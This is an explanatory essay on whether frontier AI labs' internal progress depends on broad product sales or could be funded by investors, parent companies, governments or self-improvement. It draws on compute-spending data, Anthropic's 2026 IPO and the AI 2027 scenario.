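# Does AI progress inside the labs depend on selling products? Commercial revenue, outside funding and the spread of AI

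## How frontier AI labs spend and raise money

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Most of these labs sell access to their models, either by subscription or through metered access for other firms' software. Their largest cost is computing power, or compute. It accounts for more than half of total spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026).

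People disagree about who has to fund the labs' spending. One view is that only a very large number of customers can cover it, so AI progress inside the labs cannot run far ahead of diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, households and public bodies. The opposing view is that investors, cloud companies, parent companies, governments or a few rich customers could cover it for years while most of the economy hardly uses the product.

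### What the compute is for

In practice, compute means specialised chips running in data centres. Analysts measure it by the electricity the chips draw or by the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its capacity over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Because newer chips do more work per watt, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew even more, around seventeenfold over those two years.

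A lab uses its chips for experiments, training runs and inference. Experiments include testing new ideas at small and medium scale, generating artificial training data, and training whole models that the lab never releases. Training runs are the long computations that produce models the lab intends to release. Inference is running finished models to answer requests. Experiments and training runs together make up research compute.

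AI labs spend most of their research compute money on experiments to find out what works, rather than on the final training runs for released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on final runs. The share was about 23 per cent for MiniMax and about 12 per cent for Z.ai. The sample is only three companies, and the figures measure spending rather than the amount of computing. Final runs probably make up a somewhat larger share of the computing itself, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a well-planned final run does.

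The split of compute between research and serving customers varies by lab and by year. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after devoting a larger share to research in 2024. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research than OpenAI does. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that, by the company's own estimate, serving customers took less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026.

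### Why research comes before revenue

A lab pays for a model's experiments and training run before it can earn revenue from that model. To allow for this lag, Denain and Wu matched each period of research spending to the models released a quarter later. A young company's research spending can far exceed its revenue. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai took in $27 million of revenue in the first half of 2025, while it spent about $183 million on research compute and only $9 million on running its models for customers.

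Training is a fixed cost that a lab pays once, however many people use the model, while inference is a running cost that rises with every request. Epoch AI, which calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property, says a frontier model commonly trains on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs a few dozen.

A lab can also spend more on training to make each request cheaper to serve. It can get the same quality from a small model by training it for longer than would otherwise make sense, or by training it on a larger model's answers. In Epoch AI's simple model of this trade-off, output is proportional to inference compute multiplied by training compute raised to some power. The group has previously estimated that power to be near one, with a lot of uncertainty. If it were exactly one, a lab that doubled both its training and its inference compute would get four times the output.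 The trade-off holds only over a limited range (a few orders of magnitude at most), and the calculation ignores the fall in prices that extra output would cause. Within those limits, a lab that expects many users has good reason to spend more on training before it releases a model.

### The budget identity

All of this fits into one line of bookkeeping. Over any period, the change in a lab's cash equals its revenue, plus the money it raises from outside, minus inference compute for customers, minus research compute, minus staff and other costs:

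$$\Delta M = R + F - I - X - S$$

Here $\Delta M$ is the change in cash, $R$ revenue, $F$ outside capital, $I$ inference compute for customers, $X$ research compute and $S$ staff and everything else. $X$ includes the cost of running models for the lab's own researchers and, increasingly, for AI agents that do research, because no customer pays for that use.

A hypothetical lab has $10 billion of revenue in a year. It spends $4 billion on serving customers, $9 billion on research compute, and $3 billion on staff and everything else. Its cash burn, the shortfall before any fundraising, is therefore $6 billion. It also raises $20 billion from investors, so it ends the year with $14 billion more in the bank than it started with.

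Next year revenue doubles to $20 billion, and the cost of serving customers doubles with it to $8 billion. Staff and other costs rise to $5 billion. The lab triples its research compute to $27 billion because its rivals are doing the same. It now burns $20 billion, which is $6 billion more than last year's $14 billion can cover. To close the gap, it can raise more from investors, cut research compute to $21 billion, or try to sell more. Each extra dollar of sales adds 40 cents of inference cost, so closing the gap through sales alone would take $10 billion of new revenue.

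Rearranging the identity shows what pays for research:

$$X = (R - I) + F - S - \Delta M$$

Research compute equals the margin on customers ($R - I$) plus outside capital ($F$), minus staff and other costs, plus any savings the lab draws on (a negative $\Delta M$). People who think labs need a broad market believe that the margin on customers must soon provide most of the money. Their opponents believe that outside capital can stay large for as long as labs need it.

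The identity tracks cash, which can differ greatly from accounting profit, as it does at Anthropic. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company is unprofitable under standard accounting rules. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, finds positive cash flow for the first half of 2026. It traces a paper loss of some $80 billion, which used no cash, to notes whose value rose along with the company's.

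Labs reserve data centres years ahead, but the cost enters the identity only as each payment falls due. Ortutay writes that Anthropic has signed leases and other deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, with $70 billion due within twelve months. A lab with such commitments can have plenty of cash today and still depend heavily on what it will earn or raise later.

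### Outside capital and the kinds of lab

Labs raise outside capital mainly by selling new shares and borrowing. The largest single case so far is Anthropic's initial public offering, its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, in November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the total at $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes that the company receives nothing from shares that existing holders sell. Those holders sold about 24 million of the 980 million shares, which at $83 each leaves roughly $79 billion for Anthropic before fees. Its debt is much smaller, at $6.2 billion.

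A lab's corporate structure determines which sources of money it can use. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies that rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. When revenue from customers doesn't cover their spending, they must raise the rest from outside the company or draw on savings.

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own enormous numbers of chips and earn large profits from other businesses. For these labs, $F$ is mostly an internal decision. The parent company gives the lab a share of its chips and budget, and no investor has to approve the lab's plans. Microsoft is in a similar position with the models it builds itself, though it also rents compute to OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI. SpaceX has begun to rent some of its data-centre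 capacity to outsiders, including Anthropic and Google, so it can use that capacity for its own lab or to bring in cash.

Outsiders can see much less of what happens inside a parent company. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 have the widest error bars for Google and Meta, because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between its frontier lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

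| Lab | Position | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Independent | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Inside Google | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Independent | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Inside Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | Inside SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

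A few labs have had no product. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, initially planned to sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence. With $R$ and $I$ both at zero, such a lab can spend on research only what investors have given it, minus payroll. Safe Superintelligence is the purest case of research without diffusion, though it operates on a far smaller scale than the labs in the table.

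### Diffusion, and what might outrun it

How fast labs' revenue from customers can grow depends on how fast people and organisations adopt AI. The best-known case for expecting slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and it separates inventing better methods, building products on them, and adoption, each of which has its own limits on how fast it can move. In a set of slides, Narayanan gives an example that starts with a language model, followed by a code editor built on it, then individuals making simple apps with the editor, and finally software that adapts itself to each person. The late stages are slow because people must learn new habits and institutions must change their rules, and better models do little to speed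 that up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades, though they do not expect capabilities to stall. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), states that impacts would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly.

So the normal-technology view does not by itself imply slow progress inside the labs. It describes how capabilities lead to products, which people then adopt. The claim that labs need a broad market adds that adoption also affects capabilities, by bringing in the money to develop them.

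AI that does AI research could make progress inside the labs less dependent on selling products. Outside organisations are usually expected to adopt AI slowly because of procurement rules and reluctant staff. A lab that uses its own model for its own research faces far fewer of these obstacles and needs no customers to do so. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better models help to find better algorithms, and better algorithms yield more capable models from the same training compute. Better algorithms alone cut the compute needed to reach the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. If the loop became strong enough, progress would speed up with no growth in staff or chips, which economists call a self-sustaining acceleration. Based on a rough calculation, the paper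 finds that the loop is not yet that strong but is getting stronger.

Labs take the prospect of self-improvement seriously as a business matter. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this loop the core of the company's plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that self-improvement would overcome the limits on building and deploying powerful systems, since many of those limits lie outside the systems themselves. They have since made self-improvement a research priority. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) plan regular tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers in the first round.

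Even with a strong loop, a lab may still need money for compute. Research agents need inference compute to run and experimental compute to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues list both among the bottlenecks that could limit the loop. If the loop does need ever more chips, slow adoption would hold back research at a lab that pays for them with customer revenue. A lab with patient investors or a profitable parent company could keep buying chips, and its best models could move well ahead of what most firms have learned to use.

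## The argument that labs must sell widely to keep improving their models

People who think that labs need a broad market reason roughly as follows. Their argument, the funding link, has five steps:

1. Better models need ever more compute.
2. The cost of that compute outgrows what any backer will pay without a return.
3. The return has to come from sales.
4. Sales on that scale require broad adoption.
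5. So progress inside the labs can go no faster than diffusion.

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), an essay from the newsletter Technologik, makes most of this case. Labs have so far relied on deep reserves and on investors who accept losses now in the hope of gains later. The essay argues that the spending has to make economic sense in the long run, and that real-world deployment is "one important way this happens". That wording allows for other ways, and the essay never claims that models would stop improving without a mass market. Deployment also gives labs data and shows them where their models fail. The essay predicts that models will improve faster as AI takes over more of the research, but it mainly argues against the idea that faster research would quickly transform the whole economy.

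The argument depends mostly on the claim that the return must come from sales, and in particular on how soon those sales must come. The spread of AI sets the pace of research if investors want to see customers before they pay for the next data centre, but not if they will pay today for sales they expect in ten years.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology does not depend on how labs are funded. The closest they come to linking model progress to sales revenue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is a comment on strategy. They think AI companies are reluctantly accepting that success may lie in building products and helping customers adopt them. Their example is OpenAI engineers who work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on advice about pesticides. Narayanan discusses funding in a later essay with a different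 co-author, Akash Kapur.

### How compute outgrows its backers

OpenAI's early history is a small-scale test of the first three steps. It was founded in 2015 as a non-profit, with pledges of $1 billion. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions for cloud computing and staff, more than they could raise in donations. They created a "capped-profit" company, whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and any profit beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later.

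So OpenAI did run out of donors, as the funding link predicts. But investors put money in before it sold access to its models, drawn by the prospect of sales.

Investors who expect a return do press for one. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, left OpenAI partly because he thought it gave too little attention to safety. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei admits Anthropic struggles to balance its mission against commercial pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This weakens its duty to earn a return but does not remove it.

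The best reason to doubt that backers can replace customers for long is how fast compute spending grows. Anthropic's has been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a lab that spends $10 billion one year would spend $40 billion the next, $160 billion the year after and $640 billion the year after that. Anthropic's $81 billion share sale would cover the $40 billion bill twice, about half of the $160 billion bill or about an eighth of the $640 billion bill. A backer with four times as much money could therefore fund the lab for only one more year.

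This argument assumes that labs need much more hardware, and Anthropic's pitch to investors gives some reason to question that. In a video released before its share sale (transcribed in Willison 2026), the company describes its search for "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the same chips do more. With a fourfold multiplier, a lab can train a given model on 25 units of compute instead of 100, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400.

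A lab might take the saving if it had no rivals, but a lab in a race will probably spend the full 100 because its competitors are finding multipliers too. Multipliers would invalidate the first step of the argument only if labs found them fast enough to keep improving models on a fixed stock of chips.

### Why one model pays best with many users

Labs would have a strong reason to sell widely even if their investors were endlessly patient, because a lab trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. Epoch AI derives the size of this advantage from two assumptions. Running twice as many copies of a model produces twice as much output. And a lab that trains with less compute can keep its output the same by spending more on inference: if it divides training compute by some factor, it multiplies inference compute by that factor raised to a power $c$. The two assumptions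 allow only one kind of formula:

$$\text{output} \propto I \cdot T^{c}$$

Here $T$ is training compute, $I$ is inference compute, and $c$ is the power that Epoch AI puts near one.

The lab therefore meets a given demand with the least total compute, $T + I$, when $T = cI$. If $c$ equals one, it should divide its compute equally between training and inference. To produce 100 units of output, it uses 10 units of compute to train the model and another 10 to run it. To produce 10,000 units of output, it needs 100 units of compute for each. Demand has grown a hundredfold but total compute only tenfold, so each unit of output takes a tenth as much compute.

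A lab with few users must therefore train a smaller model or charge each user much more. The same calculation also suggests that training compute would fall more slowly than demand. A lab that lost 99 per cent of its demand would still find it worthwhile to train with a tenth of its previous compute.

The numbers are only a rough guide. The formula assumes that a better model just does the same work more cheaply, but some work is beyond a weaker model no matter how many copies a lab runs. The formula also covers only a single training run, while most research compute goes to experiments. The same logic applies to experiments, though, because a lab pays for them only once too.

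The formula doesn't require the users to be customers. Epoch AI points out that the output could itself be research, and it models an imaginary economy in which AI systems make chips and use every chip to train or run more AI. Growth in that economy accelerates even though nobody buys anything for personal use. If $c$ equals one, the growth rate doubles each time the stock of chips doubles.

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for something similar. In its example, a person asks an AI system for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. One agent pays another to build a data centre, which pays a third to mine the metals, and so on. Trillions of dollars change hands before anyone buys a finished product. The essay argues that such a chain would still start from a human goal and have to deal with biology, courts and power grids. But it accepts that the economy's capacity to absorb AI will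 eventually stop being an important constraint, so even on this account the funding link may be temporary.

### Ordering compute before the customers arrive

Labs have to order compute well before they know what they will sell. In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic did not buy more compute if artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) was imminent.

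Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's revenue was then about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually, a rate that would take it to $1 trillion in two years. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of compute on that basis and revenue came to $800 billion, Amodei said in the interview, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". With fivefold annual growth, revenue would reach only $250 billion.

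The Decoder also reports that Amodei thinks revenue could take years to start coming in, even after a breakthrough. A lab could therefore have an extraordinary model and still fail because customers were slow to buy it.

This is good evidence that expected sales limit how much compute Anthropic orders. A shortfall of $200 billion is more than twice what the company later raised in its record share sale, and Amodei evidently did not count on investors to cover it. But the limit depends on a forecast, and two labs with the same customers can forecast very different sales. The Decoder reports that Amodei suggested OpenAI did not really understand the risks it was taking. If he was right, OpenAI's willingness to take risks let it order more compute than a cautious sales forecast would support.

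In the interview, Amodei gave Anthropic's revenue as $100 million for 2023, $1 billion for 2024 and $9 to $10 billion for 2025. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) gives much lower figures from the company's prospectus: $41 million, $386 million and $4.6 billion. Amodei was probably quoting run-rate revenue, which scales up a recent month to a full year and so is much higher than the actual total at a company growing this fast. Revenue grew roughly tenfold a year by either measure.

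Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, then rose 45 per cent in the third, to $16.8 billion. Growth of 45 per cent a quarter compounds to about 4.4-fold a year, a little below the fivefold growth that Amodei had described as fatal for a company that ordered compute for tenfold. One quarter proves little, and Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again. Still, the annualised growth rate fell from above tenfold to below fivefold within a few months.

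### Whether wide sales leave money for research

Selling widely pays for research only if customers pay more than it costs to serve them. Narayanan and Kapur argued in *Up the Stack* (July 2026) that this margin may not last. They rely on the Bertrand paradox, a result in economics in which price competition between firms selling identical products pushes the price down to the cost of producing one more unit.

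They think access to AI models fits the theory unusually well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models of similar quality, freely available models are good enough for a growing share of tasks, and routing software lets customers switch supplier easily. Telecom is a cautionary example from an older industry. Companies expanded fibre capacity 186,000-fold in seven years around the late 1990s, after which prices crashed and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared.

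If they are right, ChatGPT could reach every household on Earth and still leave no money for research. AI would then spread faster than it improved inside the labs, the opposite of what people who worry about runaway internal progress have in mind.

Narayanan and Kapur also calculate that the industry would need revenue of $16–32 trillion a year to recover its investment. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's economic output. They use estimates that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, and assume a net margin of 5 per cent and a five-year payback period.

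That is probably far too high. Net margin is what remains after a company has deducted the wear on its equipment, so a firm with a 5 per cent net margin has already recovered that part of its investment. Recovering $4–8 trillion over five years takes $0.8–1.6 trillion a year. If companies kept 40 cents of each dollar of sales before deducting equipment costs, revenue of $2–4 trillion a year would be enough. That is still some thirty to sixty times Anthropic's recent sales, so the argument that labs need a very large market still holds.

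Price competition has not yet squeezed Anthropic in this way. According to Parekh, its compute bill fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Narayanan and Kapur would attribute some of that to a temporary shortage of computing capacity. They expect labs to protect their margins by selling things that are harder to replace than raw access to a model, such as coding products, or AI agents that work inside a company and learn over time how it runs. Labs selling these agents would compete for the money firms spend on wages, which is far more than firms spend on software. A lab could then earn much more from each customer and would need fewer customers to pay for the same research.

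Narayanan and Kapur describe labs as being on an "upgrade treadmill", reinvesting all their revenue in training and adding more money beyond that. They do not conclude that research must wait for adoption. They grant that recursive self-improvement could make the present economics largely irrelevant, though they consider this highly implausible.

### How better models bring in customers

Sales also depend on research, which explains the warning Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, about losing to rivals without "closing the loop". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for a later stage, with no date given, in which agents could build and train models on their own. In 2023, staff were copying short pieces of code from chatbots. Agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

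Companies have legal reasons to emphasize dangers in a prospectus, so the warning alone might be weak evidence. But Anthropic made a similar point in its video for investors, where it presented compute multipliers as an advantage that rivals would find hard to copy and predicted that Claude would come to discover them entirely by itself. It also gave an example of AI already cutting the cost of compute. Moving Claude to a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers several months, but Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, did it for AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help.

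The slow third quarter of 2026 suggests that customers react quickly when a lab's models fall behind. Mowshowitz blames it partly on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. He says users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions a data-retention problem and a possible seasonal dip, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from quality.

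A lab that is short of money has good reason to cut research last, because weaker models would drive customers away. It can also grow without AI spreading further, by taking customers from its rivals, but the labs as a group cannot. Funding for the industry as a whole should therefore depend more on the spread of AI than funding for the leading lab does.

### The strong and the weak version

The claim that AI progress depends on sales revenue has a strong version, in which progress stops without a broad market, and a weak version, in which a smaller market slows it. The strong version is false at small scale. OpenAI kept improving its models before it sold access to them, and Z.ai spent nearly seven times its revenue on research compute in the first half of 2025. No lab has tried to spend hundreds of billions a year without customers, so it is unknown whether the strong version holds at that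 scale.

The weak version is much easier to believe, but the slowdown could be small. If compute grows fourfold a year, halving a lab's compute puts it only six months behind where it would otherwise be, and cutting it to a tenth puts it about twenty months behind. Under Epoch AI's formula, a lab with a hundredth of the market would choose to use a tenth of the training compute. So a drastic loss of customers might set a lab back less than two years, provided that it could still pay for the same rate of growth.

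The delay becomes much longer if the growth rate itself falls. Once a lab has raised all it can from outsiders, its research budget can grow only as fast as the margin it earns from customers. If that margin doubles each year, an increase in compute that used to take one year takes two, and the lab falls further behind its earlier growth path every year.

Anthropic has not reached that point. Even if its revenue kept growing at the rate of its slow third quarter, it would grow slightly faster than the company's compute spending has. But Parekh notes that Anthropic expects its revenue growth to slow, possibly by a lot, and unless its need for compute also grows more slowly, it will have to get the difference from sources other than its customers.

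## The argument that other money can replace a broad market

People who reject the funding link agree that somebody has to pay for the compute, but they deny that the money has to come from a broad market. Other payers could provide it for their own reasons, and each is a counterexample to a different part of the argument for the link.

| Payer | Why it might pay | Claim it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
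| Investors | They expect enormous profits later | Sales must come before the next round of money |
| Cloud and chip companies | The lab buys what they sell, and other tenants can use the data centres if it fails | The return must come from the lab's own customers |
| A parent company | It has profits from other businesses, which better AI could protect | A lab needs sales of its own |
| Governments | They want a military or intelligence advantage | Every backer wants a financial return |
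| A few rich industries | Each user gains a great deal from a better model | Large sales require broad adoption |
| The lab itself | Its models speed up its research, or earn money directly | A model needs customers to be worth its cost |

A lab doesn't need all of these. One would do, or a mixture, and perhaps only for a few years.

Sales to rich industries could bring in as much money as a broad market. A lab could take in $40 billion a year from about 170 million people paying $20 a month, or from 4,000 firms paying $10 million a year each, though in the second case most of the economy would not use the product.

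Governments are the clearest exception, because they can pay for work that never earns money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would start a formal project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard of his forecasts after two years, found growing national-security involvement but no such project yet.

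Unlike the other substitutes for sales, a lab's use of its own models to speed up research doesn't directly bring in money to pay for things like electricity. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made research engineers about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, later rising to about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic. This speedup mostly saves on staff, which cost less than compute. To help with the compute bill, the lab would have to use its models to get more out of the same chips or to earn money, for instance by trading in financial markets.

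### Raising the money without showing the product

A 2025 forum post, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, takes this reasoning to an extreme. It describes a company that automates its own research, builds AI that surpasses people in every domain, and keeps all of this secret. The post suggests that labs don't already work this way because founders like to launch products, well-known products attract staff, and investors want to see growth in users and revenue. If AI did most of the work, hiring would matter less and founders might change their minds, but money would be a harder problem to solve.

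The post's estimates of the cost run from $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10–100 billion as a working guess. Private backers have paid for projects of that size, including the Channel Tunnel (about $21 billion in today's money) and the Gorgon gas project in Australia ($54 billion). Anthropic has since raised $81 billion in a single share sale, so the money exists. But Anthropic had published accounts and fast-growing sales, so its share sale is poor evidence that investors would give as much to a lab with neither. The low end of the working guess also looks dated, as Anthropic now spends nearly $10 billion on compute in three months.

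A secretive lab could still earn money by continuing to charge for weaker models, by giving a few quantitative trading firms limited access to its best ones, or by competing with those firms itself.

One commenter doubted that investors would see enough value in it. The commenter argued that slightly worse models are often cheap and good enough, so rivals would take much of what a better model could earn, and that nobody knows where OpenAI or Anthropic will make money in five years. The author answered that competition was already fierce and investors were putting in huge sums anyway. Both can be right, because competition may lower what investors will pay and still leave enough for a very large research programme.

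### Keeping the best models inside

A lab may also have good reason not to sell its best model even when customers want it. A rival that buys access to the latest model can use it to help build the next one, without having paid to develop the earlier generations. The lab could instead keep its best agents for its own research and sell weaker general models, or strong models that do only one job. It would still need customers, perhaps a great many, but the products they used would no longer show how advanced the lab's best models were.

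Dean Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) gives another reason why outsiders could misjudge the pace of AI progress. Ball expects AI agents to increase each frontier lab's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands, almost entirely out of public view. Most people already can't keep up, so they might not notice a sharp acceleration. Ball compares them to a bystander trying to tell a car passing at 200 miles per hour from one passing at 300.

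This weakens one argument for the funding link, that slow change in the wider economy is a sign of slow change in the labs. It doesn't show who would pay. Ball accepts that compute may remain scarce even with many automated researchers, and people at the lab would then still have to compete for it.

### Who pays in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known scenario in which progress speeds ahead inside one fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the pace of its algorithmic research, and it keeps Agent-2 for internal use. Customers have only older models until July. By then rivals are selling models close to Agent-2 in capability, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of its current internal model.

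OpenBrain might seem a natural case of research funded by patient investors. In fact it lives mostly on sales. Romeo Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, projects revenue of $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, against compute costs of $40 billion and $100 billion. (The scenario itself gives $35 billion of revenue for 2026, which would leave the company slightly short.)

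So in the scenario, research still depends largely on customers' money, but customers don't get the resulting models until much later, if at all. In Dean's projection, the share of compute that serves customers falls from 33 per cent in 2024 to 13 per cent at the end of 2027, while the share used for research experiments rises from 4 per cent to 35 per cent.

This takes very high profit margins. Dean's quarterly figures imply that OpenBrain spends about $20 billion on compute for customers in 2027 and earns $7 of revenue for each of those dollars, compared with a little over $2 in 2024. If Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur are right about price competition in *Up the Stack*, OpenBrain probably couldn't charge that much with rivals only months behind. But Dean suggests that companies and institutions might pay high prices for early access to sensitive capabilities, such as automated cyber defence.

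FutureSearch, a forecasting group that worked on parts of the scenario, looked for a way that OpenAI could reach about $100 billion in annual revenue by mid-2027. Its *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) finds only one, in which about two-thirds of the revenue comes from agents that do whole jobs or large parts of them, such as customer service and software engineering. Revenue from these agents would have to grow 125-fold in about two years. That is very fast diffusion by any ordinary standard, and OpenBrain would have to achieve most of it before July 2027 while holding back its best models.

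*Comments on "AI 2027"* called the $140 billion forecast implausible, partly because OpenAI expected revenue of only a little over $125 billion in 2029. The forecast looks much more plausible now. Starting from its third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would reach $140 billion in 2027 if its revenue grew by about 22 per cent a quarter, half its growth rate in that slow quarter.

In the scenario, cloud companies share the risk with customers. The hardware OpenBrain uses in 2026 costs about $200 billion to own, five times its compute bill for the year. Cloud companies own much of it and rely on OpenBrain to keep paying rent. The Department of Defense is also a growing customer. By August 2027 the White House has a contingency plan to take data centres from OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise the company's share of the world's AI compute from 20 per cent to 50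 per cent faster than sales could.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has changed its forecasts several times. When the scenario came out, the group considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though its median forecasts were somewhat later. In July 2025 it moved its median forecast for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do all of a lab's coding faster and more cheaply than the lab's best engineer. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast for a similar milestone, when a lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

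A later date would give OpenBrain more time to build up sales, but the company would also have to pay growing compute bills for another year or more before its research sped up.

### Whether it is enough to pay later

Defenders of the funding link can reply that nearly everybody in the table wants their money back. Investors want profits, which have to come from customers. Cloud companies want rent, and a parent company has shareholders who will ask what the research is for. On this view, other money only postpones the lab's dependence on the market. The postponement could end as it does in one of the futures in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI*, where firms take years to fit AI into complicated work, the promised transformation doesn't arrive, and private funding for huge new training facilities dries up.

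The reply is mostly right, except about governments. But postponement is enough for the other side if the decisive progress comes before the lab's funders have to be repaid. Progress could be decisive by ending AI research's need for ever more outside money, by letting the lab suddenly earn so much that its old debts hardly matter, or by convincing a government that it can't let the lab fail.

How long outside funding can replace revenue depends on how fast compute spending grows. If Anthropic lost all its customers and had only the $81 billion from its share sale to spend on compute, the money would last two years at its recent rate of about $10 billion a quarter. If spending kept growing fourfold a year, the money would last just under a year.

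In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's models go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at everything over the course of 2027. But *AI 2027* also describes it as plausible that this stretch could take up to five times as long. If compute costs grew 2.5-fold a year, as Dean projects, five years would cost about 64 times as much as the first year alone. Investors could easily fund a lab through the fast version, but in the slow version the lab would almost certainly need a very large market along the way.

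*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* helps the case for postponement by noting that most of the data-centre building would happen before the explosion started. In the crucial months, a lab would mainly be using capacity that somebody had already paid to build. Ball similarly notes that the labs' largest data centres were due to open just as automated research began in earnest. A lab that rents would still have to pay as it goes, but it wouldn't have to persuade anyone to finance a new site during those months.

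Even the kind of bankruptcy Amodei fears would not undo the progress. Investors would lose their money, but whoever bought the company would get the model.

The weak point in this argument is that nobody knows in advance how long backers will have to wait. They must decide each year whether to continue, and because disappointing sales are one of the few hard facts they have, they could give up a year too early. So even a lab that could succeed without a broad market may need enough customers to keep its backers confident.

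### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Both sides could accept most of the reasoning so far and still expect very different futures, because they disagree about these questions:

- How much more compute does research need once AI does most of the work? If the answer is "not much", a lab could live on its existing money for years.
- How much of the bill do customers already pay, and is their share rising?
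- Would investors keep paying if sales stalled while the models kept improving?
- If a lab stopped paying its rent, could cloud companies find other tenants for that many chips?
- How much of their profits will Google, Meta and Microsoft put into research that doesn't pay for itself?
- Would any government spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on a lab?
- Can a few thousand firms pay as much as a mass market would?
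- How long can a lab keep its best model to itself before its rivals take its customers, or before it misses what those customers would have taught it?

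## The argument that AI research could speed up on the compute labs already have

A third position is that if AI systems improve algorithms fast enough, a lab could keep training better models on the chips it already controls, and advance a long way before any new revenue arrives. Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, but a lab can start using a better algorithm almost at once.

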